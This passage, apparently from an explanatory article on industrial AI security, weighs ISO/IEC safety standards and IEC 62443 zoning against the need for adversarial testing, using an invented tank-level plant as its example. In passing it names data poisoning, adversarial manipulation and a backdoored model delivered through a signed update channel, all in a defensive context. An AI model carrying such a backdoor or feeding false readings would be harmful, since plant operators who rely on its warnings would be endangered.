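**ISO/IEC on functional safety.** ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is a technical report, so it contains guidance but no requirements. It covers, among other arrangements, a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment, like the 2.40-metre limit in the PLC. A series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will contain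 worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series covers security threats only through general considerations, so it is unlikely to specify which attacks a plant should run. The separate ISO/IEC 24029 series on robustness is more specific about methods, but testers still have to set the pass threshold themselves.

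### Is existing OT security enough?

Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that owners who follow the IEC 62443 series should have "little risk from embedded AI". The series divides a plant into zones and allows only approved connections between them. If an AI component tries to contact anything outside its zone without permission, the network blocks it. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, an equipment supplier, agrees that AI doesn't fundamentally change how plants should manage security.

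The breach figures in the article partly support this view. In a 2025 IBM study, 13% of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. The figures cover company-wide systems, not plant equipment, but they suggest that basic controls are a sensible place to start. If anyone on a plant's network can write to the PLC, fixing that is more urgent than choosing an attack program.

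Others want additional measures. Sean Tufts of Claroty, an industrial security company, recommends validating third-party models before deployment. ETSI (2026) considers AI a distinct security challenge, with risks such as data poisoning that traditional software did not present. ISA, Reynolds's former organisation, also goes further than he does. It treats the 62443 series as a foundation and calls for controls against model drift, bias and adversarial manipulation from the start.

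People disagree partly because they have different risks in mind. Zones work well against a model that sends data to an outside server, or an intruder trying to reach the model from the office network. They do much less against false readings sent over an approved connection. The invented plant must allow its PLC to send the tank level to SCADA, and a network rule can allow that message without checking whether the reported 2.10 metres is correct. A model with a backdoor can also arrive through the approved update path with a valid signature.

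Relying on zones alone is particularly unsuitable for an anomaly detector, since one of its purposes is to raise an alarm after someone has got past them. Tests that only assume the zones hold would leave out the situation in which the plant needs the detector most. Network security also can't show how a model handles a stuck gauge or a start-up.

Reynolds's position is more convincing for functions with little influence on the process. If a maintenance model only reads exported data and an engineer checks each recommendation, existing security controls and ordinary fault tests may be enough. A function needs its own adversarial tests once operators rely on it to warn them of danger or it can write to equipment.
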